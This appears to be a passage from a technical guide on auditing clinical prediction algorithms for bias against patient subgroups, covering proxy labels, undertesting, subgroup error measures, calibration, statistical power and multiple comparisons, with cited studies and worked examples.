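A label can be complete and accurate but measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to find patients with complex health needs, who can then get extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The algorithm's label was the total cost of a patient's care over the year, rather than the patient's need. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

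The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th for it. The researchers compared the scores with how ill each patient was and how much their care later cost.

The algorithm was well calibrated for cost. Among patients with the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the algorithm badly underestimated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm could predict cost accurately and still underestimate Black patients'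 needs because their care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of conditions.

The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure because it includes only diagnosed conditions. If poorer access to care left more illnesses undiagnosed in Black patients, the true gap was even larger. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia.

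To estimate how this affected access to the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

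| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A developer could defend any of these labels using ordinary performance measures. But using chronic conditions instead of total cost as the label nearly doubles the share of Black patients in the top group.

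Doctors did little to correct the algorithm. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores. The difference could easily be due to chance. A hospital should not assume that its staff will notice and compensate for a biased label.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

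Auditors can look for this problem by writing down what the model is supposed to find, then checking its calibration against a second measure closer to that purpose. In this case, the hospital already had the necessary data. Undertesting is harder to deal with, because the label measures the right thing but is missing for some patients.

### Treatment decisions taken as the correct answer

When a model predicts a clinician's decision, such as whether to admit a patient, an audit measures only how well the model agrees with past decisions. Suppose 100 children in each of two groups need admission, and clinicians admit 80 from the first group and 60 from the second. A model that reproduces every decision will have a measured sensitivity of 100% in both groups, although it misses 20 children who need admission in the first group and 40 in the second.

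*Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (Coggan, Bischops and colleagues, 2025) examines 339,400 visits to a children's emergency department in Boston. The share of visits ending in admission was 25.5% for non-Hispanic White children, 12.5% for non-Hispanic Black children and 12.2% for Hispanic children. After the researchers matched visits on many factors, including the main complaint, vital signs, diagnoses, insurance and how crowded the department was, the odds of admission were still 23% lower for Black children and 20% lower for Hispanic children than for White children.

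The differences began before the decision to admit. Each child gets a triage score soon after arrival, from 1 (needs immediate lifesaving treatment) to 5 (least urgent). Black children had 30% lower odds of scoring 2 than comparable White children. Even among children with the same score of 2, Black children had 14% lower odds of admission.

The researchers trained a model on these visits to predict admission, and by the end of a visit its AUC was 0.97. They used SHAP values to estimate how far each input raised or lowered a prediction. A non-urgent triage score lowered the predicted chance of admission more for Black and Hispanic children, while an urgent score raised it more for White children. The model seems to have learned the pattern in the clinicians' decisions.

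This evidence is only suggestive. A group's average SHAP values depend partly on how often its members get each score, so they can differ between groups even if the model treats a given score identically in everyone. Coggan and colleagues also report the model's performance for all children together, so it is unclear how much the different weights changed any group's predictions.

### Comparing decisions at equal severity

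Auditors can check whether past decisions were unequal by comparing how often clinicians tested or treated similar patients in each group. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) did this for emergency departments in Boston and Ann Arbor in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*. They paired visits by Black and White patients with the same age, sex, complaint and triage score.

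Among all visits in Boston, 69.6% of White patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count. Among paired visits, the figures were 63.0% and 61.3%, so most of the raw gap reflected differences in the patients or their triage scores. White patients also had troponin tests more often overall, but after pairing, 17.2% of White patients and 19.3% of Black patients had one. The results in Ann Arbor were similar.

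The 2022 paper on undertesting had also found, without adjusting for severity, that Black patients in the Boston hospital's data were tested at lower rates. The paired results suggest that most of an unadjusted difference like this may have causes other than undertesting.

The gaps that remain are small, but they could still affect labels. Some definitions of sepsis include blood cultures, which detect infection in the bloodstream. After pairing, 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients in Boston had a blood culture, a relative shortfall of about 8%. If the same shortfall applied to sick patients in the earlier example, clinicians would test 80% of them in one group and about 74% in the other. With the same flagging rates, true sensitivity would be 68% and 64%, a much smaller gap than in the example.

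Pairing also discards many patients. Only 51% of Black patients' visits in Boston and 69% in Ann Arbor had a match, and the results may not hold for the rest.

*Potential source of bias in AI models* (Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 15,601 intensive care patients with sepsis from the same Boston hospital, found a difference in the opposite direction. After adjustment, Black patients had 19% higher odds than White patients of a lactate test on the first day. Women were as likely as men to have that first test, but they had lactate measured about 6% less often over the whole stay. Auditors therefore can't assume that clinicians undertest minority patients, and have to check the tests on which their own label depends. The study included only patients who already met the criteria for sepsis, so it could not detect patients whose sepsis went unrecognised because nobody ordered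 the tests.

Equal severity is hard to define when severity is measured from incomplete records. As one alternative, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens suggest a threshold test, a statistical method that can estimate how high a patient's risk has to be before clinicians order a test. A higher threshold for one group would indicate that the group is undertested.

### Applying one group's treatment rule to another

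Comparing rates works well for a single decision, such as whether to order a blood count. But treating sepsis involves many decisions over several days, each depending on how the patient responded to the last. For treatment like this, an auditor can train a model to imitate how clinicians treat one group, such as men, and then apply it to another. For a female patient, the model estimates how clinicians would have treated a man in the same recorded condition, and the auditor compares that estimate with the treatment she received.

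Jeong, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference*, set out to do this for sepsis. They prepared one dataset of 9,306 intensive care encounters at the Boston hospital in the two testing studies, and another of 54,594 patients from a network of 12 New England hospitals. Each patient's record was a series of hourly measurements, including vital signs, blood results and urine output. The treatments were intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They divided the dose of each into five levels, which gave 25 possible combinations at any hour.

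Their simplest method was behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the clinician's choice from the patient's recorded state. The model predicted the combination of doses with an AUC of 0.83, so it had learned a good deal about how clinicians treat sepsis. They also described more complex methods, including inverse reinforcement learning.

That figure measures only how well the model imitates clinicians. Jeong and colleagues left the comparison between groups for future work, so the study does not show that any group was treated differently from similar patients in another group. Their plots of average treatment over time show that women generally received lower doses of vasopressors than men, and similar amounts of fluids for most of the period, but the plots do not adjust for how ill the patients were. The study is best read as a design for an audit, with evidence that the first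 step is feasible.

Completing the comparison requires a baseline, because a rule that imperfectly imitates treatment decisions will differ from real treatment even when care is equal. Suppose a rule learned from men predicts vasopressors in 50% of women's hours in intensive care, but the women received them in 42%, a gap of eight points. If the rule also predicts 50% for a new set of men, who received them in 49%, about seven of those eight points need an explanation specific to women. If the new men received them in 43%, the rule's errors explain nearly all of the gap.

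Undertesting can distort this method too. Jeong and colleagues filled gaps in the intensive care data by carrying forward the last value or interpolating between values, and they used the average for the period before the first measurement. If clinicians test one group less often, its recorded values will more often be out of date or artificially average. The rule would then base its treatment recommendations on an inaccurate picture of the patient, and the auditor could mistake the result for unequal care.

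### What a difference in treatment does not prove

Clinicians see things they do not record. Two children with a fever and the same vital signs can look different to an experienced nurse. Coggan and colleagues found that racial gaps in admission were wider when children's vital signs were normal, and suggested that subjective judgement was affecting borderline cases. Their explanation is plausible, but recorded data are also least informative about how sick a child is in these cases, so unrecorded severity could produce the same pattern.

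An auditor can at least calculate how large an unrecorded difference between groups would have to be to explain a gap in admission rates. Suppose that an unrecorded complication doubles the chance of admission, and that 10% of Black children have it. About 38% of White children would need to have it for it to make Black children's admission rate 20% lower than White children's (1.10 ÷ 1.38 ≈ 0.80). Clinicians may be able to judge whether such a large difference is believable among children already matched on complaint, vital signs and diagnoses.

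Some patients decline a test or ask to go home, and the record may not mention it. These refusals can depend on earlier care. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Patients accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black. A lower testing rate caused by refusals may therefore still be a problem for the hospital to fix, and it leaves gaps in the labels whether or not the hospital could have prevented it.

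Even a real difference in testing does not show which group received better care. Coggan and colleagues found that girls had more laboratory tests than comparable boys but were less likely to be admitted afterwards, and they suggest that clinicians may have overtested girls. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues could not tell whether the gaps they found meant too few tests for one group or too many for the other. If clinicians order unnecessary tests for the majority, equal testing rates would be the wrong target.

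Adjusting for severity can account for a difference in care between groups, but it can also hide unequal care. Triage scores are a convenient measure of severity, but nurses assign them, and the Boston children's study found differences between groups in these scores too. If staff underrate how ill Black patients are, comparing patients with the same score means comparing sicker Black patients with healthier White ones, and equal treatment would look fair. But leaving the score out discards real information about severity, so it is sensible to run the comparison both ways, as Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues did. Their results were similar with and without the triage score, which makes it less likely that biased scores were hiding a large gap. The same difficulty, known as confounding, affects estimates from patient records of how well a treatment works.

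### Checks that rely less on past decisions

The best check is to score the model against an outcome that does not depend on a clinician's order. Death nearly meets this condition, as does blood pressure in primary care, where staff measure it routinely. A laboratory value exists only for patients who had the test. For an admission model, an auditor could count how many of the children whom the department sent home soon came back seriously ill. If clinicians had wrongly discharged more children from one group, more of that group should return. But families who live far away or distrust the hospital may go elsewhere, so follow-up needs to include other hospitals.

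If no such outcome exists, clinicians can review the charts of a random sample of untested patients from each group. In the interpreter example from the previous section, those would be patients without a second troponin test. Reviewers should not know the model's prediction or, where possible, the patient's group. The main limitation is that reviewers can read only what someone wrote down, so a chart that omits a patient's chest pain will look reassuring.

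A sensitivity analysis recalculates the results under different assumptions about what is missing. (It is unrelated to a model's sensitivity.) Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend stating assumptions about unrecorded variables clearly and simulating the worst case. For group B in the worked example, an auditor would know that the model flagged 80 of 100 recorded cases, but not how many cases were unrecorded or how many of those the model flagged. The table shows what the model's true sensitivity for group B would be under a range of assumptions.

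| Unrecorded cases in group B | Model flags none of them | Model flags 20% | Model flags 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 25 | 64% | 68% | 74% |
| 50 | 53% | 60% | 70% |
| 100 | 40% | 50% | 65% |

Chart review can then narrow the range. Suppose that 600 patients in group B had no test, and reviewers find 20 sick patients in a random sample of 120 of their charts. That implies about 100 unrecorded cases among the 600, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66 to 146. If the model had flagged four of the 20, its true sensitivity would be about 50%, or between 44% and 56% across that interval if the flagging rate stays at 20%. The auditor could already reject the measured sensitivity of 80% for group B, but would need to review group A's charts in the same way before estimating the gap between the groups.

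## Measuring prediction errors in each subgroup, including small ones

After checking the labels, the auditor can compare them with the model's predictions in each group. Suppose a model covers 9,000 majority and 1,000 minority patients, and 10% of each group have the event. The model flags 720 of the 900 majority patients with the event (80%) and 60 of the 100 minority patients with it (60%). Its overall sensitivity is 78% (780 of 1,000), close to the majority's because nine-tenths of the patients with the event are in the majority group. Even if the model missed every minority patient with the event, overall sensitivity would still be 72%.

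### What each measure can miss

Suppose also that specificity is 90% in both groups and that doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least 10%.

| | Majority | Minority | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged, with the event | 720 | 60 | 780 |
| Flagged, without the event | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 78% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
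| Positive predictive value | 47% | 40% | 46% |
| Net benefit per 100 patients | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.8 |

Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, would be a poor choice here. It is 89% for the majority and 87% for the minority, a difference of only two points, although sensitivity differs by 20 points. A model that flagged nobody would be more accurate than this one, at 90% in both groups.

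The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the event. Doctors can use it to judge how seriously to take a flag, but it depends heavily on how common the event is. If only 5% of minority patients had the event, and the model's sensitivity and specificity were the same in both groups, the predictive value would be 30% for the minority and 47% for the majority. The event rate among unflagged patients is also worth checking. In the original example, 4.7% of unflagged minority patients have the event, about twice the 2.4% among unflagged majority patients.

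Net benefit combines both kinds of error in one number. If t is the threshold, then

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t ÷ (1 − t)) ÷ number of patients.

The threshold expresses how many unneeded treatments are worth accepting for one that a patient needs. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A 10% threshold for advanced surgery means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one on a patient with cancer, so a false positive counts one-ninth as much as a true positive. In the example, net benefit is (720 − 810 ÷ 9) ÷ 9,000 = 0.07 for the majority and (60 − 90 ÷ 9) ÷ 1,000 = 0.05 for the minority. The minority's shortfall of 0.02 is equivalent to two fewer correctly treated patients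 in every 100.

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures and recommend reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the event. A subgroup audit should also include sensitivity and specificity, although they are not on that list, because they show most directly how many ill patients a model misses in each group. It has to report both, since a developer can always raise sensitivity by flagging more people.

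### Why the threshold matters more than the ranking

When a score triggers treatment, a patient's care depends on whether their score is above or below the threshold, but the AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's estimates by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

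If a model halved every minority patient's estimated risk, its AUC within the minority would stay the same. But with a 10% treatment threshold, only patients whose original estimate was at least 20% would still get treatment. An AUC calculated separately in each group also never compares minority patients with majority patients, so it can't show whether sick minority patients score lower than healthy majority ones.

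In the chest X-ray audit by Bissoto and colleagues, the AUC was 0.86 for Black patients and for all patients combined. Yet the model detected a larger share of enlarged hearts in Black patients and also raised more false alarms for them. It ranked Black patients' images about as well as other patients' images, but its cut-off produced a different mix of errors for Black patients.

An intensive care model shows how far ranking and calibration can diverge. Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026), in *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, predicted death in hospital within 30 days from the first six hours of each stay. These are some of their results, with average predicted risk worked out from the calibration gaps they report:

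| Group | Patients | AUC | Average predicted risk | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9,806 | 0.897 | 10.5% | 10.6% |
| White | 6,465 | 0.888 | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| Black | 895 | 0.906 | 10.1% | 7.7% |
| Other or unknown race | 1,826 | 0.914 | 13.7% | 16.7% |
| Aged 80 or over | 1,840 | 0.853 | 16.8% | 17.1% |

The model ranked risk more accurately among patients of other or unknown race than in any other racial group, but it underestimated their risk by three percentage points. Its ranking was least accurate among the oldest patients, though their average predicted risk was nearly correct. An auditor who checked only the AUC would have worried about the oldest patients and missed both poorly calibrated groups.

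Good average calibration can also mask errors, because overestimates for some patients can cancel underestimates for others. When Ismukhamedova and colleagues applied their models to other hospitals' patients, the average gaps between predicted and observed risk were small, but the models overestimated risk by up to 16.7 percentage points in the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk. If a group is large enough, the auditor should therefore plot observed against predicted risk across the whole range.

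The most important measure also depends on how staff use the score. For a sepsis alarm, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, would compare missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, because delayed antibiotics can kill. They also prioritize missed cases for a readmission score that decides who gets extra support after discharge. But for a mortality score that doctors consult before discussing goals of care with a family, they choose calibration, because the number itself influences the conversation.

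### Net benefit when groups have different risks

The majority and minority in the example have the same event rate, which makes their net benefits comparable. If a condition affects 2% of one group and 6% of another, a perfect model has a net benefit of 0.02 in the first group and 0.06 in the second. If nobody gets treatment, net benefit is zero in both groups, although the second group loses more.

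Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose an adapted version:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − event rate + λ × net benefit.

Here λ is the proportion by which the treatment reduces risk. The first part of the formula, 1 − event rate, describes how well off the group is before anyone uses the model. A score of 1 means the condition no longer burdens the group.

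The researchers tried this on models that predict type 2 diabetes within five years, using data on 477,558 people from UK Biobank, a British research cohort that was 94.3% White. Anyone with a predicted risk above 15% would join a lifestyle programme, which the researchers assumed would cut that person's risk by 58%. The figures below are subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people.

| Group | No programme | Programme guided by a model that includes ethnicity | Gain |
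|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

On the adapted version of net benefit, Asian people gain the most from the model but are still the worst off, because diabetes is about three times as common among them. Dividing the gains by 0.58 gives the ordinary net benefit, about 12 per 10,000 for White people and 95 per 10,000 for Asian people. On that measure alone, the model seems to serve Asian people eight times as well as White people.

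A version of the model without ethnicity underestimated risk in the Asian, Black and other groups, and the benefit to Asian people was 32 per 10,000 lower (95% confidence interval 16 to 49). Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also simulated offering the programme to a random 5% of people. This narrowed the gap between White and Asian people by 25 per 10,000, but only because unneeded treatment made both groups worse off. Auditors should therefore report each group's result as well as the gap between groups.

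### How much a small group can show

In the opening example, the model caught 60 of 100 minority events, a sensitivity of 60%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with a result. Here, the interval is about 50% to 69%, calculated with the Wilson method, a standard method for proportions that works fairly well in small samples. The majority's sensitivity of 80% is well outside this range, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

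If only ten events had occurred in the minority group and the model had caught six, measured sensitivity would still be 60%, but the interval would run from about 31% to 83%. The true sensitivity might equal the majority's or be less than half of it.

It is better to calculate an interval for the difference between two groups than to use the common shortcut of checking whether their separate intervals overlap, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. Comparing a group with the overall figure also understates the gap, because the overall figure includes the group. Bissoto and colleagues avoided this by testing each group against all the patients outside it.

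In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) show how little some public datasets can reveal about prediction errors in small subgroups. They tested two published models that use heart ultrasound scans to detect aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. The dataset has 599 labelled scans, including 505 from White patients, 43 from Asian patients, 27 from Black patients and 17 from Latino patients. Each of its three predefined test sets has about 120 scans, with no more than eight from any one of the three smaller groups.

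The table shows balanced accuracy for one of the models. This is the share of scans the model graded correctly within each of three severity grades, averaged across the grades.

| Group | Balanced accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| White | 73.6% | 62.7–83.8% |
| Black | 62.7% | 0–100% |
| Asian | 59.7% | 33.3–100% |
| Latino | 88.7% | 33.3–100% |

In the three test sets, the model's AUC for Black patients was 0.50, 1.00 and 0.50, and the interval for their average covers every possible value. That interval is too wide to show whether the model performs worse for Black patients, although the averages for Black and Asian patients resemble the familiar pattern of worse performance in groups with less data. The other model ranked Latino patients perfectly in two test sets and exactly backwards in the third, which had three scans from Latino patients. Feeney and colleagues conclude that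 there is insufficient evidence that the models are valid for any of the sex, racial or ethnic groups, which is different from finding that the models are biased.

Calibration plots need even more patients. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with a predicted risk of up to 5%, the observed risk varied from about 0 to 30% between studies. An auditor could easily mistake one of these calibration curves for proof of a serious fault in the model.

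### An audit of an end-of-life model

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) reports an early hospital audit that includes an example of a suspicious result in a small group. The audit covered two models at Stanford that estimate the risk of death within about a year. The hospital wanted to use them to identify patients who should have a conversation about their wishes for future care. The audit took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months.

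One of the models was Epic's commercial End-of-Life Index. For cancer inpatients, the auditors used a threshold of 45%. Waiting to see who died would have taken too long, so two oncologists said whether they would be surprised if each patient died within a year, and "no" counted as a positive label. Patients recorded as Hispanic or Latino with their race listed as "Other" stood out.

| | All records | Hispanic or Latino, race "Other" |
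|---|---|---|
| Number | 150 | 30 |
| Positive labels | 105 (70%) | 22 (73%) |
| Positives that the model flagged | 28 (27%) | 2 (9%) |
| Observed ÷ expected positives | 3.0 | 6.9 |

The last row divides the number of positive labels by the number the model predicted, so a figure above 1 means that the model underestimated risk. It did so for both groups, but much more for Hispanic patients. The counts imply that the model predicted an average risk of 11% for Hispanic patients and 26% for the others, although the oncologists labeled similar proportions of the two groups positive.

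The model flagged 2 of 22 positives in the Hispanic group (9%) and 26 of 83 outside it (31%). The gap is large, but a Fisher exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.06. The evidence of a difference in calibration is stronger, because the intervals for the Hispanic group (5.6 to 8.6) and overall (2.7 to 3.4) don't overlap. Both intervals may be too narrow, however, because some patients appeared more than once when they returned to hospital.

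The labels are also a limitation. If the two oncologists were too pessimistic about the Hispanic patients, the model's estimates for them were less wrong than they seem. Lu and colleagues cite a review in which the sensitivity of the "surprise question" for actual deaths ranged from 12% to 93% across studies. The result justifies investigating the model, but it doesn't show that the model missed more Hispanic patients who went on to die.

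The audit also shows that bootstrap intervals can be misleading in small subgroups. Lu and colleagues used this method, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data, and got an interval of −5% to 18% for the 2 of 22, even though sensitivity can't be negative. The model flagged none of the 13 Hispanic men with positive labels, and the interval ran from 0 to 0, which implies no uncertainty despite the small sample. Wilson intervals would be about 3% to 28% and 0 to 23%.

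### Planning the number of events

An auditor can work out before the audit whether a group is large enough. The most familiar rule is to have at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. It comes from *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015), which repeatedly resampled a large dataset to test six published models. Riley and colleagues regard such rules as only a starting point, because precision also depends on factors such as the spread of the model's predictions. They advise choosing an acceptable interval width for each measure, calculating how many patients each one requires and using the largest number.

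The number of patients needed can vary greatly. To measure the ratio of observed to expected events with the same precision, Lu and colleagues needed 176 patients in primary care, where they expected 20% to have a positive label, but only 19 in oncology, where they expected 70%. This helps explain why data from 30 Hispanic patients could provide fairly good evidence about calibration but not about sensitivity.

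The ability to detect a gap in sensitivity depends mostly on the number of minority patients who have the event. The next table assumes that the majority has 900 events and a sensitivity of 80%, as in the opening example. It gives the approximate number of minority events needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level.

| True sensitivity in the minority | Minority events needed | Minority patients, if 10% have the event |
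|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 500 |
| 70% | 190 | 1,900 |
| 75% | 1,330 | 13,300 |

A hospital with 1,000 minority patients would probably detect a 20-point gap but could easily miss a 10-point one. If labels require chart review, reviewing extra minority charts is a better use of time than reviewing a proportional sample, because the estimate for the majority is already fairly precise.

The choice of test can also matter. *FairTree* (2026), a method for finding groups in which a model makes larger errors, includes two alternative tests. In its simulations with 500 patients in total, one test kept high power when the minority made up only 20% of the sample, while the other had low power at every minority share.

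Some groups are too small for any test to show that a model performs worse for them. If a model's sensitivity in other groups is 50%, it will miss every event in a group with only four events about 6% of the time by chance, so even the worst possible result wouldn't be statistically significant at the 5% level. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) similarly calculates, for each group size, how large a share of the group a model would have to leave unflagged before that counted as evidence of a disadvantage.

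Auditors therefore usually set a minimum group size and, for smaller groups, report the counts without drawing a conclusion. Lu and colleagues treated results based on fewer than ten patients as inconclusive. In their primary care data, a single positive label among three Pacific Islander patients made the observed number of positives 50 times the expected number. The minimum should apply to the number of patients used in each calculation. For example, a group of 500 patients with five events is large enough to measure specificity but not sensitivity, which is calculated only from the patients who had events.

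A small sample is a poor reason to leave a group out of the audit. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, say that researchers should be expected to evaluate models in key subgroups, "especially when sample sizes are large enough". Someone could read that as permission to omit the smallest groups, which would hide the lack of evidence about them.

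### Correcting for many comparisons

If an auditor runs independent tests on 20 groups at the 5% level, and the model performs equally well in all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 48 groups, a result would need a p-value of about 0.001 or less to count as significant.

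The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% ÷ 48, the second with 2 × 5% ÷ 48, and so on. The auditor then reports the gap with the last p-value to fall below its limit, and every gap with a smaller p-value. Another option, the Romano–Wolf procedure, uses resampling to account for patients shared between groups such as "women" and "women over 80".

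Every correction for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to detect, and missing a real gap may do more harm than investigating a false one. It makes sense to correct only for the short list of groups fixed in advance, and to report the other results uncorrected and labelled as exploratory. Ismukhamedova and colleagues, for example, used fixed limits on the AUC and calibration to flag five of 18 subgroups, and they describe these results as exploratory and unadjusted. Their limits ignore uncertainty, so a group can be flagged or missed by chance. The group of 348 Hispanic patients was not flagged, with an AUC of 0.878 against a limit of 0.867, but the interval ran from 0.808 to 0.937, so the true AUC could be below the limit.

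### Large gaps with little evidence

Roy and colleagues tested *KAISEN*, a set of audit procedures, on simulated patients so that they would know which disparities were real. They generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and compared groups defined by 15 characteristics, such as income, race and housing, and by three combinations of characteristics. The gap in the table is the largest difference in sensitivity or in the false-alarm rate between any two groups. The detectable gap is the smallest gap that, by their calculation, they could reliably detect given the number of events.

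| Characteristic | Average gap (points) | Events in the smallest group | Detectable gap (points) | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance combined | 70 | 3 | 102 | Not tested |
| Income | 51 | 12 | 52 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 | 9 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 | 123 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 | 30 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 | 149 | 15 | 0 of 16 |

The combined groups had the largest gaps and the least evidence. With three events in the smallest group, a gap would have to exceed 100 points to be detected, which is impossible. Part of the 70-point gap is probably noise, since it is the largest difference among 14 small groups. The gap by race was larger than the gap by food security but was statistically significant in fewer diseases, because the smallest racial group had nine events, compared with 123 in the smallest food security group.

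The ratio of each gap to its detectable gap predicted significance better than the raw gap did, with a rank correlation of 0.78 instead of 0.56. But the detectable gap is only a rough guide. Disability had a gap of 9.5 points and a detectable gap of 17, yet it was significant in all 16 diseases, perhaps because the test pooled three simulated cohorts and also used false alarms. The simulation doesn't measure how common such gaps are among real patients, but small groups make gaps harder to detect in real data too.

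The result for age is the easiest to misread. The audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points, so the fact that the 11-point gap was never significant does not rule out a real disparity. Roy and colleagues say that an audit in this position cannot distinguish "absence of disparity from absence of resolution".

### Borrowing strength from other groups

An auditor can make a small group's estimate more stable by combining it with results from other groups. In the empirical Bayes method, the new estimate is a weighted average of the group's own result and the average across groups. The group's own result gets more weight if it is based on more events, or if the groups differ more from one another.

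Suppose sensitivity averages 78% across groups, and the groups' true sensitivities have a standard deviation of ten percentage points. If the model caught six of ten events in one group, that group's own result would get a weight of about 29%, and its estimated sensitivity would move from 60% to 73%. If it caught 60 of 100 events, the weight would be 81% and the estimate 63%.

Pooling reduces false alarms, and across many groups the estimates will usually be closer to the truth. But it moves a small group's estimate towards the average whether or not the model fails that group. A group with a true sensitivity of 50% and only ten events would probably look almost normal. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding which group to examine next, but they shouldn't be treated as proof that a small group is safe, and the raw counts should always appear next to them.

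*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) pools data more selectively, using a regression to estimate how performance varies with characteristics that groups share. Results for older patients and for Black patients can then both inform the estimate for older Black patients. A regression that only adds the effects of age and race will miss a failure specific to older Black patients. The paper uses goodness-of-fit tests to investigate which characteristics drive the differences in performance.

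### Groups on which models disagree

Two models can perform about equally well overall but give the same patient different risk estimates, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If the models disagree mostly about patients in one group, that group's care depends on which model the hospital happened to choose.

In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared two models that predict whether intensive care patients will die in hospital, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and a logistic regression. For each of 158 groups chosen in advance, he calculated an index that combines the difference between the models' AUCs with the group's death rate, so that a given difference counts for more when the death rate is higher.

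In nine groups, the difference in AUC was distinguishable from a minimum set beforehand. Eight of these groups involved patients with a cardiac diagnosis, so the results are closer to one finding than to nine. Only the broad cardiac group, with 3,386 patients, was large enough for adequate statistical power. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over had the highest index, but there were only 581 of them. No group met all the criteria for high priority.

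Statistical power fell quickly as the groups became more specific. It was adequate for 75% of groups defined by one characteristic, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. In simulated groups of 25 patients, the method reported a difference between the models 61% of the time when there was none, so a significant result in a very small group is also weak evidence.

More basically, the two models in the application differed too much in performance. The framework is meant for models that are about equally good, which Adu Bonsu defined as having an overall AUC within 0.02 of the best. The random forest had an AUC of 0.802 and the logistic regression 0.753, so some of their disagreement may only mean that the logistic regression was worse. He acknowledges this and kept the original limit. The ranking of groups was also unstable, with a correlation of only 0.03 between the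 index and the AUC differences in a separate set of patients.

Disagreement between models is still a useful warning, because it shows that the choice of model matters for a group. Agreement is less informative, because two models trained on the same biased labels can make the same mistake about the same patients.

### "No gap found" and "too few patients to tell"

If a report lists only statistically significant gaps, readers can't tell a group with good results from one with hardly any data. To distinguish them, the auditor should decide in advance what size of gap would matter clinically, then calculate a confidence interval for the gap between each group and the majority. The table assumes that a gap of ten percentage points matters and that the model detected 720 of 900 events in the majority group.

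| Minority events caught | Measured gap (points) | 95% interval for the gap | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 20 | 11 to 30 | Gap found |
| 400 of 500 | 0 | −4 to 4 | No gap of ten points or more |
| 6 of 10 | 20 | −3 to 49 | Too few patients to tell |
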